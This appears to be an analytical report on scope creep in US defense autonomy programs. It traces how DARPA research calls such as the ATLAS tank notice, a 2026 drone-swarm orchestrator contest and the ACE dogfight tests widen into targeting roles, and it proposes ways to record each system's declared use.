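# Scope creep in defense autonomy programs, from research proposal to high-stakes deployment

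## How a defense autonomy project moves from research call to fielded system

Project Maven, a Pentagon software effort, began in 2017 to analyze drone video and now supports target selection. Defense autonomy projects often follow a similar path. A research sponsor pays for something narrow or exploratory, it works, and some years later soldiers rely on it for a job in which an error can kill.

Such growth can be proper if someone decided on the new job and checked that the system could do it. To find out, an assessor needs the system's declared use, which is the written statement of its function, its operating conditions, the targets or people it affects, the human role and the consequences of error. Scope creep is the expansion of use beyond that statement without both a decision to expand it and evidence that the system can do the new job. It can be hard to see because a project passes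 through several organizations on its way to the field, and each writes its own account of the system's purpose.

### Who does what

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for risky, early-stage research, which its small staff contracts out to companies and universities. Its director, Steven Walker, told Congress in 2018 that about 220 government employees, nearly 100 of them program managers, oversaw some 250 programs (*Statement by Dr. Steven Walker*). Matt Turek, a deputy office director at the agency, said in an interview at the think tank CSIS that by March 2024 roughly 70 percent of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024).

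Program managers stay at DARPA for three to five years on average. Walker attributes the agency's sense of urgency to these short terms, and he may well be right. The short terms also mean that the person who first wrote down a project's purpose has often left before the result reaches a unit. For instance, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research started work on the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile in 2009, and in 2018 Walker expected it to become operational later that year.

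The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own laboratories and research offices, which tend to work closer to what their service already wants. The Defense Innovation Unit looks for commercial technology that the military could adopt quickly. Program offices buy the systems. They write requirements, manage contractors, arrange tests and look after each system once troops have it. If all goes well, the system becomes a program of record, an approved acquisition effort with its own line in the defense budget, and operating commands then use it.

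Some of these arrangements are changing. In the summer of 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, officials were still setting deadlines to firm up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), so it is too early to know how much influence it will have over what fielded systems do.

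### An imaginary project, from call to field

Suppose DARPA wants a small drone that flies ahead of a supply convoy and reports blocked roads and damaged bridges.

A program manager first has to sell the idea internally. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, the manager gathers needs from the military and possibilities from engineers, perhaps pays for a small seed study, and then has to convince an office director and finally the DARPA director. They judge the idea by a list of questions from George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. The questions cover what the program is trying to do, how people do it today, who cares, the risks, cost and schedule, and what "exams" will check for success. These are good questions, but none covers which uses the program rules out, and a research sponsor will naturally read the one about risks as a question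 about whether the idea might fail.

The government then issues a solicitation, a public call for proposals that describes the work it wants to fund. DARPA usually uses a broad agency announcement. For the imaginary drone, DARPA might ask for software that finds obstacles on rural roads in daylight and shows them to a human driver, who picks the route. The solicitation is often the first public statement of use an assessor can obtain. Companies and universities respond, and DARPA makes awards to two of them, each with a statement of work narrower than the call.

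In the prototype stage that follows, the winners build the system and test it before anyone decides to buy it in quantity. They fly the drone over desert roads, where it finds the roadblocks. Soldiers at the trial notice that it is also rather good at spotting parked trucks, and someone adds trucks to the demonstration for visiting officers. Nobody has done anything wrong at this point, and it would be unusual for a research program to tell its engineers to ignore what they notice.

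Transition is the handover from the research sponsor to a military service, an acquisition program or operating units. It can take several routes. For the anti-ship missile, DARPA set up a deployment office with the Navy and Air Force inside its own headquarters. In the CSIS interview, Turek said DARPA passed the algorithms from its program for detecting manipulated images and video to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, which was to assess them and demonstrate them across the force. He also described an indirect route, in which companies turn DARPA research into commercial products and the Defense Innovation Unit brings the best of them back into the department. Turek considers this route sometimes the most efficient, partly because a company with other customers can maintain the product. An assessor is also most likely to lose track of the project's origins on this route, because the product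 arrives with the company's description of what it does and the file may not include the original solicitation.

Suppose an Army program office adopts the drone. Its requirement is for "route reconnaissance", which now also covers vehicles near the road, though it sounds like the same job.

Fielding is the last stage, though it can come sooner than the paperwork suggests. The Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines fielding as making a weapon system available for operational use, or placing it into such use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments. The definition applies regardless of the acquisition approach and expressly includes prototyping efforts, so a unit that takes ten prototypes on a real operation has fielded them. It covers only weapon systems, but it is sensible to apply it to the unarmed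 drone as well.

The unit uses the drone to check roads. One day, under fire, it passes the drone's truck sightings to a mortar team. The software has not changed since it flew over the desert, but a wrong label can now get a civilian driver killed.

A project must pass review gates between the research call and fielding. At each gate, a named authority must approve the project before it may continue. Which gates apply, and when, depends a good deal on how the government funds the work and what type of agreement it signs.

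### Budget codes, readiness levels and contract types

The Pentagon sorts its research and development money into eight categories, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out. Codes 6.1 to 6.3 run from basic research to advanced technology development; 6.4 pays for advanced components and prototypes, 6.5 for system development and 6.7 for upgrades to systems that troops already have or that the department has approved for full production. (The other two cover management support and software pilot programs.)

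The upgrade category is the largest, though it is easy to overlook. In fiscal 2025 it took 37 percent of the main research appropriation, compared with 13 percent for categories 6.1 to 6.3 combined. A new function can reach the field as an upgrade to an old system without ever appearing in the budget as a new one. Funding for prototypes (category 6.4) is also growing quickly. In *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Department of War (the Department of Defense's secondary name since September 2025) requests $103.8 billion for this category in fiscal 2027, up from $35.7 billion in fiscal 2025. More than half of the request is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to provide outside the annual appropriations, so the final figure could be much lower.

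Technology readiness levels are a nine-point scale of maturity that NASA devised and the Pentagon adopted. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7, in an operational one. At level 9, the finished system has succeeded in real missions. A level means little without the task and environment it applies to. The imaginary drone might be at level 7 for finding roadblocks in a desert but at level 3 for telling army trucks from civilian ones in a town.

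Other transaction agreements are contracts that sit outside most federal procurement rules. Congress allows them for research and prototypes, largely to attract companies that would otherwise avoid government work. If the government held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, it can usually award production to the same company without another competition, so the wording of the prototype's original purpose matters beyond the prototype stage.

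Congress created the middle tier of acquisition in 2015 as a pathway for prototyping or fielding a system within about five years, with fewer formal requirements than a major program. It has one track for rapid prototyping, which should produce something troops can use, and another for rapid fielding of technology that already works.

### The case for letting uses widen

DARPA exists to fund ideas whose best use nobody knows yet. Walker told Congress that no other Defense Department agency had the mission of working on projects so likely to produce revolutionary capabilities, or so likely to fail. He listed the internet and small satellite-navigation receivers among the results. If DARPA had limited its 1960s network research to a declared use, it would have produced only a better way for a few laboratories to share computers.

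The same point applies to much of DARPA's current work. Turek described the agency's investments as ranging from building capabilities that fighting units need quickly to creating research communities where it sees a gap in understanding. A program manager funding a new research community could not honestly list the eventual uses of its work, so a rule requiring such a list would lead managers to make one up.

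This argument seems right but limited. The famous successes are weaker evidence than they look because DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, as Cheney and Van Atta caution about their own case studies. More importantly, the argument supports freedom to look for new uses, but gives no reason to skip the check once somebody has found one. Widening a system's purpose carries little risk in a laboratory, where a wrong output spoils an experiment, and much more once a unit acts on the output. A research sponsor can therefore leave the purpose loose at the start and still require whoever takes over the system to write a new declared use and test against it.

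Planned growth is what this looks like when it goes properly: someone with authority decides on the wider use, and someone gathers evidence for it. DARPA's SIGMA program developed phone-sized radiation detectors to find nuclear material in cities, and tried out a network of 1,000 of them in 2016. In the 2018 testimony Walker said that the agency was looking at extending the system to chemicals, explosives and biological agents. He announced the wider aim while it was still an aim, which left time to find out whether the new detection worked. (The 2016 trial could not have settled that.)

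DARPA's stealth aircraft program, Have Blue, set out in the 1970s to show that a combat aircraft could be very hard to detect. After successful flights in 1977, the Pentagon's research chief, William Perry, pushed for a real weapon, and the program passed at once to the Air Force. The Air Force skipped the normal development and prototyping stage and received its first F-117A in 1981. This was not scope creep in the usual sense, because the purpose hardly changed and senior officials clearly made a decision. They knowingly accepted less evidence than usual for a weapon going into production. Cheney and Van Atta add that only a dozen or so people in the Defense Secretary's office, DARPA and the Air Force knew of Have Blue. A system's declared use can therefore be secret, as long as the people who approve the system have read it.

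Widening a system's use can be acceptable, and legal scholarship on the related idea of function creep helps explain when it becomes objectionable. That work mostly concerns databases and surveillance. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper role that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each step looks like a little more of the same, so nobody notices that the steps add up to a change in kind, and a change that should have been debated is not. The imaginary drone goes from roads to trucks beside roads to trucks as targets, and a sensible officer could approve each step in a minute.

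Koops's test is about debate, which is not enough for weapons. A committee could spend a month debating whether to use the drone to direct mortar fire, then deliberately approve it without knowing how often the software mistakes a bus for an army truck. The definition of scope creep therefore requires evidence as well as a decision.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describes function creep as normal for algorithmic systems rather than an aberration, since the possibility of adding functions is one of their core features. This is hard to deny for software that labels images. But if everyone can foresee the added uses, the sponsor has less excuse for not preparing. Two tools can help. A re-review trigger is a change defined in advance, such as "any use of the drone's output to direct fire," that suspends an approval until someone has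 examined it again. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. If the use changes, reviewers can see that the argument no longer applies.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and decision-support systems

Countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the United States has had working definitions since 2012. The current ones, in the 2023 directive, may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in early September, and no new text appears to be public.

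An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it, a version the Department of Defense calls "operator-supervised". The directive requires a high-level approval, called a senior review, for some autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, and steer to the one the operator chose, all on its own.

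Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on what the operator selects. If the operator sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific target group. If the operator sends it to hit any tank of a given model that it finds in a valley, the weapon is autonomous because a tank model is not a specific target group. In principle, it could be the same missile in both cases. Certain homing munitions that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If a unit stops following those procedures, the weapon can change category even though its code stays the same.

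A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Examples include the convoy drone's software and software that proposes targets to a human commander. The Defense Science Board (2016), a panel that advises the Pentagon, treated advisory systems and self-driving vehicles as parts of one spectrum of autonomy. The weapons directive is narrower because it excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. Advisory software can therefore fall outside the directive even when people use the advice to decide whom to strike.

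Some analysts object to that line. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the department treat targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, arguing that the software now fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and determines when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommends only tighter definitions within the existing scheme, and warns that using the terms interchangeably risks dangerous oversights in deployment.

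It is usually more useful for an assessor to ask whether the role is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong output can directly contribute to death, serious injury or the loss of a vehicle. The answer depends on what people do with the output, not on the system's label or whether a human is involved. A person who has ten seconds to accept a recommendation and no other source of information will accept most of the software's errors. The department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses over a system's whole life. The drone's desert trials covered only its use by a driver choosing a road, so by that standard they did not cover its use by the mortar team, even though the drone was unarmed throughout and a soldier made every decision to fire.

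## Recording the use that the solicitation describes

The solicitation for the imaginary convoy drone described its use in one sentence. Real solicitations can be long, and they mix what the sponsor will fund with what it hopes for. It helps to sort the text under five headings: function, operating conditions, targets or people affected, human role, and consequence of error. This is an unofficial working scheme, and another assessor might reasonably divide the text differently.

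### Filling in the five headings

The function entry describes what the system does in plain verbs, such as "finds obstacles on roads." "Improves situational awareness" is too vague to use because it fits almost anything a sensor does. Operating conditions are the place, weather, speed, type of vehicle and state of communications in which the system has to work. The entry for targets or people affected should include bystanders as well as whatever the sponsor wants the system to detect.

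The human role field needs the most care. On January 8, 2026, in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, a lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) includes both accounts. "Human in the loop" would fit either one, though they give the operator quite different jobs. A better entry names the decision the person makes, the information and time they have to make it, and the decisions that software makes alone. For example, DefenseScoop (2026) reported on a swarm solicitation that sought AI agents able to assign roles to robots by themselves, so an operator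 might approve a mission without choosing which drone does what.

The assessor often has to infer the consequence of error, and should mark it as an inference. The convoy drone can report a roadblock that isn't there, which sends the convoy on a detour, or miss a real one, which could lead to the loss of a truck and its crew.

If the sponsor left a heading blank, the record should leave it blank too, so that nobody can later claim the original tests covered an unspecified condition or human role. The assessor should also keep a dated copy of the call, since sponsors sometimes edit their calls.

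### Separating funded tasks from aspirations

A funded task normally comes with a deliverable, a test, a deadline or a share of the money, while an aspiration is usually only expressed as a hope. According to guidance for a 2026 drone-swarm contest, quoted by Breaking Defense, the software "must be designed to function effectively under intermittent connectivity" and "may also eventually need to" run without access to the cloud. A company can fail the first requirement, but the second is a warning about the future, so a successful entry would not show that the software works when cut off.

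Some solicitations fall between requiring a capability and not mentioning it. In a solicitation for a long-range, ground-launched drone, the Defense Innovation Unit listed range, payload and cost as "primary" desired attributes and automatic target recognition as a "secondary" one. A secondary attribute can still help a company win. The assessor should record it as wanted but not required, then check whether the winning product has it and whether anyone tested it.

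Even when a solicitation describes a task clearly, it is only an offer to fund that task, so the assessor should also check the statement of work if it is available.

### What research calls say about military use

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, examined such calls, starting with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's public grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, then kept only PDF files, which left 7,187 documents dating from late 2007 to late 2023.

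The authors put these into a database searchable by keyword, date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which identified programs that reissue nearly the same call each year. The authors also sorted passages into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. These tools helped them choose documents, which they then read and interpreted themselves.

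Researchers have found that funding calls labeled basic research repeatedly name battlefield uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds university scientists, quotes the official definition of basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but also requires a connection to long-term national security needs. An Army call addressed to historically Black colleges and universities asks for research on laser sensing that "could be used" over the battlefield, such as to support artillery targeting. In the terms used above, the sensing research is the funded task and the artillery support is an aspiration.

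The paper also describes a recurring pattern, called "one small problem", in which the sponsor praises an existing method, names a limitation, and offers money to remove it. One call cites the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning (training software by trial and error) at chess and Go, then raises doubts about whether it applies to practical problems. Another, from 2018, refers to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. By 2020 the tone had changed, and a call cited the success of self-driving cars on American roads as support for machine learning, although those cars were still in limited trials at the time.

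This pattern seems to be weak grounds for criticism, since any research call has to name an unsolved problem. But the caveats are useful to an assessor because they are the sponsor's own dated statements of what did not yet work. If a later product relies on the same method, someone should be able to point to the test that showed the problem had been solved.

For DARPA, the authors searched for "AI" and used 101 results from 2010 to 2023. One was the March 2010 call for Mind's Eye, a program to build a "smart camera" for uncrewed ground vehicles and possibly other platforms. The camera was meant to recognize actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and alert a person by text message. The software was also supposed to learn what was normal in a scene and predict what would happen next. A diagram in the call shows a boy carrying a box towards a soldier, with the prediction that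 he will hand it over.

The funded task was to develop perception software intended for surveillance on real missions. The people affected already included a child near an armed soldier. Widder and colleagues point out that in a real operation, the child's approach might lead the soldier to use lethal force. An assessor could therefore have filled in "consequence of error" in 2010, well before anyone proposed connecting such a camera to a weapon.

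The study does not estimate what share of basic research calls name a military use, and the authors describe their analyses as "indicative." Other readers might interpret the same passages differently, particularly if they do not share the authors' opposition to American militarism. The documents are calls, not awards or fielded systems, so they cannot show what anyone built. The authors say that studying contracts would deepen the work. The calls come from a grants website and mostly address academics, so they are a poor guide to what the Pentagon asks of companies.

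### Is it creep if the sponsor said so?

A reasonable reply is that the Defense Department pays for research because it expects military benefits, and stating them openly is honest. A scientist who reads "artillery targeting" in a solicitation can decline to apply. It would be far worse to omit the phrase and use the results for artillery targeting anyway.

Some recent solicitations state the intended use explicitly. *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Smith, 2026) describes a contest in which each entry must pair an uncrewed boat with at least two drones that can strike a target and report the damage. The Defense Innovation Unit aims to field the result within 120 days. That may be too fast for good testing, but using the boats to launch strikes would not be scope creep, because the contest requires that capability.

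The reply is right about what counts as creep. That is compatible with Widder and colleagues' main objection, that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about where their work leads. Still, a solicitation can mention a use that nobody has approved or shown the system can perform. If one sentence about artillery in a research call counted as a declared use, sponsors could protect themselves by listing every use they could think of. The record should include an aspiration and mark it as one, but the use still needs approval and evidence before a unit relies on it.

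### The Army's 2019 tank notice, line by line

In February 2019 the Army invited companies and universities to a meeting about the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, or ATLAS. Inside Defense quoted the main lines of the notice, and the blog post *US to use AI to help tank crews in targeting* (2019) reproduces more of the system's description.

The description begins with the Army's "desire" to use recent advances in computer vision and machine learning. This aspirational wording is appropriate because the Army was asking for white papers and had not yet chosen anyone to do the work.

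The Army wanted to develop "autonomous target acquisition technology". Acquisition means detecting and locating a target, so "autonomous" here applies to the search, not the shooting. But the technology "will be integrated with fire control technology", the equipment that aims and fires the gun. That wording is definite, so the declared function included both finding targets and aiming at them from the start.

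The purpose was to let ground combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews do by hand. This speedup is the only measurable goal in the description, which gives no figure for how often the system may mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.

The word "engage" caused most of the trouble. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said the phrase was essentially the UN's definition of lethal autonomy. But Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) reports that a military "engagement" can mean anything from destroying something to talking to it, and that a better infrared sensor counts as a "lethality" upgrade. An assessor should record that the verb is ambiguous and that the Army needs to say what it meant, rather than choose between these readings.

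Finally, the system would combine sensors, processing and fire control in "a weapon system" to demonstrate them. This demonstration is the closest thing to a task in the description, which contains no commitment to field anything.

Army engineers soon supplied much of what was missing, in interviews for Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019).

| Heading | Army's description, February 2019 | Engineers' account to Breaking Defense, March 2019 |
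|---|---|---|
| Function | Acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster | Spot and rank possible targets, then point the gun |
| Operating conditions | Ground combat vehicles | First demonstration on a 50 mm gun |
| Targets or people affected | "Targets" | Includes people, such as someone who seems to be carrying a weapon |
| Human role | Blank | Crew judges hostile intent, looks through the gunsight and presses a switch to fire |
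| Consequence of error | Blank | Crew might trust a wrong suggestion; engineers say they are aware of the risk |

By then the Army had already faced a public controversy over the notice. On February 26 the news site Quartz reported on it under a headline about "AI-powered killing machines". Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) then reported that, according to officials, the Defense Secretary's office had "suggested" changes to the notice and new talking points were coming.

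Gizmodo's *U.S. Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder* noted that the Army kept the solicitation's original wording and added a paragraph. Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* printed the new text, in which the Army places ATLAS under DoD Directive 3000.09, denies any change in policy, and promises to evaluate the program's uses of AI against legal and ethical standards.

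None of this supplies an entry for any of the five headings. The paragraph does not commit the Army to having a person fire the gun. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not require a human in the loop either, and a Pentagon spokesperson advised the outlet not to describe the department's requirements in those terms. The engineers' sentence about a firing switch was much more informative than the official correction.

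Breaking Defense concluded that the solicitation's text had changed but the work had not, and later evidence mostly supports this. C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes a prototype that the Army showed to reporters that October. A sensor scanned the surroundings, and software displayed images of possible threats on a touchscreen. When the operator touched one, the turret turned towards it and the system recommended ammunition. The operator then decided whether to fire. In *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, an Army video, Thompson (2020) still promised three engagements in the time of one. By then, "Automated" in the name had become "Aided".

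The function, the speed goal and the human trigger had all survived. The engineers' 2019 account does not mention the ammunition advice, though it fits within "fire control". This evidence is weakened by its timing, because the engineers gave their interviews after the bad headlines, when they had reason to stress the human role. A design document from before February 26 would be better evidence of what the Army originally planned.

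Russell's deeper worry was that the Army could easily remove the approval step later. Breaking Defense agreed that this was physically possible, since a motor could press the switch. The human role can also shrink without new hardware. C4ISRNET reported that going from detection to firing could take seconds, which may leave little time for the careful look through the gunsight that the engineers described. A sensible re-review trigger for ATLAS would therefore cover changes to the time and information the gunner gets, as well as to the switch.

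The vehicle matters too. Army officials stressed in 2020 that ATLAS could go on any chassis or turret. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) describes work by one of the two centers behind ATLAS, with DARPA, to put target recognition on small drones. Calling this scope creep in ATLAS would require evidence that the drones use its software. If they do, tests from a tank turret would be little evidence of how well the software recognizes things from above.

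### A drone-swarm contest that widens by design

In the 2026 contest with the guidance about lost communications, the sponsor announced the widening of scope in advance. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which continues Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone effort, opened the contest on January 13 with up to $100 million in prizes. They wanted an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken or typed orders into instructions for a group of uncrewed vehicles. One sample order was "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left".

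The contest has five phases, and the later ones go beyond what sounds like traffic control. According to DroneDJ (2026), the first phases involve only code, later ones add real vehicles and "target-related awareness and sharing", and the end point is "launch to termination". A Bloomberg story carried by ArcaMax attributes the same phrases to a Pentagon description. The Decoder takes them to mean acquiring targets and ultimately engaging them.

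The move towards targeting therefore seems well supported, although these reports probably all come from the same Pentagon text. The last phase is less certain, because "launch to termination" could mean a strike or just running a mission from start to finish. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) mentions only "increasingly complex portions of the problem", though a senior official says in it that the software will directly affect the vehicles' lethality.

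Announcing a program's direction early is much better than letting it emerge. Companies knew enough to decide whether to take part. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its submission had succeeded.

But an announcement does not replace the decision or the evidence. Dropping companies that fail a phase tests whether a company should continue, not whether the military should add targeting. Success at moving boats into formation is also poor evidence that the software can handle information about targets. All the phases are due within about six months, and successful companies are promised immediate follow-on contracts, which leaves little time to look into this. An assessor should fill in the five headings separately for each phase and ask who approved the differences.

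Suppliers of components need their own records. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or authorizing targets. This declared use is admirably narrow, but the translation could become safety-critical even if OpenAI's function stays the same. Another sample order tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". If the software drops the condition in an early phase, some boats move when they should have waited. If it makes the same mistake once the vehicles can attack, people could die.

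### Why such cases cannot show how often uses widen

ATLAS is well known because of a headline, and people write histories of Project Maven because its role grew. Cases chosen this way can show how a project's scope widens and which records would have revealed it, but not how often this happens. Estimates based on them may be too high or too low, because projects that stayed within their purpose attract little attention, and so do projects that widened quietly.

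To estimate the rate, researchers would have to pick solicitations at random from a fixed period and fill in the five headings for each before finding out what happened next. They would then follow every project, including those that were dropped. The 7,187 documents that Widder and colleagues collected would be a good starting list for university research, but company contracts would need another source. Transition rates would not be a substitute, because a project can reach troops with its use unchanged, and its use can widen while it is still in the laboratory. Secrecy would also leave gaps, quite possibly among the weapons projects where the answer matters most.

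## Comparing air combat tests with the roles later claimed for them

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program (ACE) is a good first case because the agency published the program's purpose in 2019 and publicized most of what followed. ACE taught software to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. The Air Force is now buying uncrewed jets to fly beside its fighters, and officials have presented ACE as a step towards them. Some of the evidence from ACE applies to those jets, but less than the publicity suggests.

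### A dogfight as a test of trust

DARPA posted the solicitation for its Air Combat Evolution program on June 5, 2019. According to the official description, reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), the program would "increase warfighter trust in combat autonomy" by automating maneuvers within visual range.

DARPA used the dogfight as a test problem and expected real dogfights to be rare, according to *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019). It chose dogfights because new fighter pilots train on them, the goal is clear, the outcome is measurable, and physics limits what either aircraft can do. A pilot who trusted software with such a fight might let it do the flying and concentrate on directing a group of uncrewed aircraft.

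From the start, DARPA had mentioned drones that work with fighters, so it would be unfair to call them a hidden purpose. A record under the five headings would list close-range maneuvering as the funded function and command of a drone group as an aspiration.

The agency planned to move from simulation to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size ones. Dan Javorsek, the program manager, promised that the fights would become harder and more realistic only after pilots were confident that the software was trustworthy. This condition is sensible, but pilots' confidence can be misplaced. In the CSIS interview, Turek said DARPA's work on explainable AI had found that people whose first experiences with a system go well may come to trust it too much.

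DARPA also set out to measure trust. Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their bodily responses for signs of whether they trusted the AI. The agency's 2023 announcement describes this work but gives no trust scores. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, as telling reporters that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms" of flying. Valpiani was describing the software's behavior, whereas in 2019 trust had meant how pilots felt about the AI. Both are worth measuring, but an assessor who reads that ACE "built trust" should ask which is meant.

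### Five wins in a simulator

Before hiring ACE's algorithm developers, DARPA held a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to attract AI talent from places such as the gaming community. Eight teams took part, according to DARPA (2019). Their programs flew simulated F-16s in a tournament. In August 2020 the winning program, from Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot with the callsign Banger in all five of their simulated fights.

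The contest was much simpler than air combat. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) lists its main limits as one aircraft against one, within visual range, with guns only. The software also had "perfect state information", meaning the simulator gave it the exact position and motion of both aircraft. Banger, the human pilot, got only part of this information. Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the software's aiming "superhuman" but cautioned, as Aviation Today (2020) reported, that nobody has such complete information in a real theater of war.

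The software could also fly more dangerously than a sensible pilot would. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The Washington Times (2024), which quotes DARPA's account of the five-match sweep, adds that the winner had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from turns that would damage a real jet or passes that would risk a collision.

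None of this was a flaw in a contest meant to attract developers. Five wins over one pilot would be a small sample in any case. But DARPA's description of the contest changed. In its notice *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019), the agency called the demonstration "independent of" ACE. By 2023 it was calling the contest "the ACE program's AlphaDogfight Trials", and a year later Turek called the trials the program's starting point. The two were technically linked, since DARPA (2020) expected ACE's developers to build on the algorithms from the trials. Even so, an assessor should interpret the 5–0 result in light of the contest's own purpose and conditions.

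### The flights in a real F-16

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, including some drones. In December 2022 it flew with software from four developers: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The software faced simulated opponents and used simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

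Using this jet let DARPA skip the small uncrewed aircraft it had planned as the second stage. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the program manager, estimated that this saved a year or more. The trade seems reasonable because a full-size fighter gives more realistic flight data. But the Air Force's new drones are also uncrewed, so by skipping that stage the program lost a chance to learn about flying without a pilot aboard.

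Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* lists 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022. ACE shared them with an Air Force Research Laboratory program, Autonomous Air Combat Operations, whose software fought one-on-one beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. DefenseScoop (2024), citing the Defense Department, gives a total of 21 ACE test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Adding the two counts would probably count some flights twice. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began, but the Defense Department's total appears to include the dogfights.

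Over those 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, as Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Engineers could load a new version while the jet waited to take off, and the crew could switch between versions in the air. This is an excellent way to do research, but it makes the results harder to combine. A safe flight with one version is weaker evidence about a later version with thousands of changed lines, and the totals cover programs from several developers.

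In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by software, faced an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The software began with defensive maneuvers, then moved to offensive ones, and finally flew nose to nose with the F-16. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could disengage the AI, but Kohler reports that they never needed to during the dogfights. The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips" that cut off the experimental software when it reaches a set limit, and Kohler does not say how many times these activated. An assessor should ask for the count, because the absence of pilot interventions is weaker evidence of the AI's safety if the trips activated often.

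Officials described their precautions much more fully than their results. They withheld the win-loss record for "national security reasons". Hefron argued, reasonably, that asking who won missed much of the tests' purpose, which was officially to show that the team could test such software safely. But the announcements also omit how many engagements took place and how each developer's software performed. DARPA acknowledged "some differences" between simulation and flight, and Valpiani said the software had sometimes behaved in ways the team did not expect, but neither said what happened.

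### What the flight-safety review added

In a flight-safety review, a test organization decides whether it can safely attempt a planned flight. Public accounts of ACE describe the precautions but not the reviewers' questions, so crediting the review with each precaution takes some guesswork. Still, to fly safely, the team clearly had to produce evidence that the simulator contest had not.

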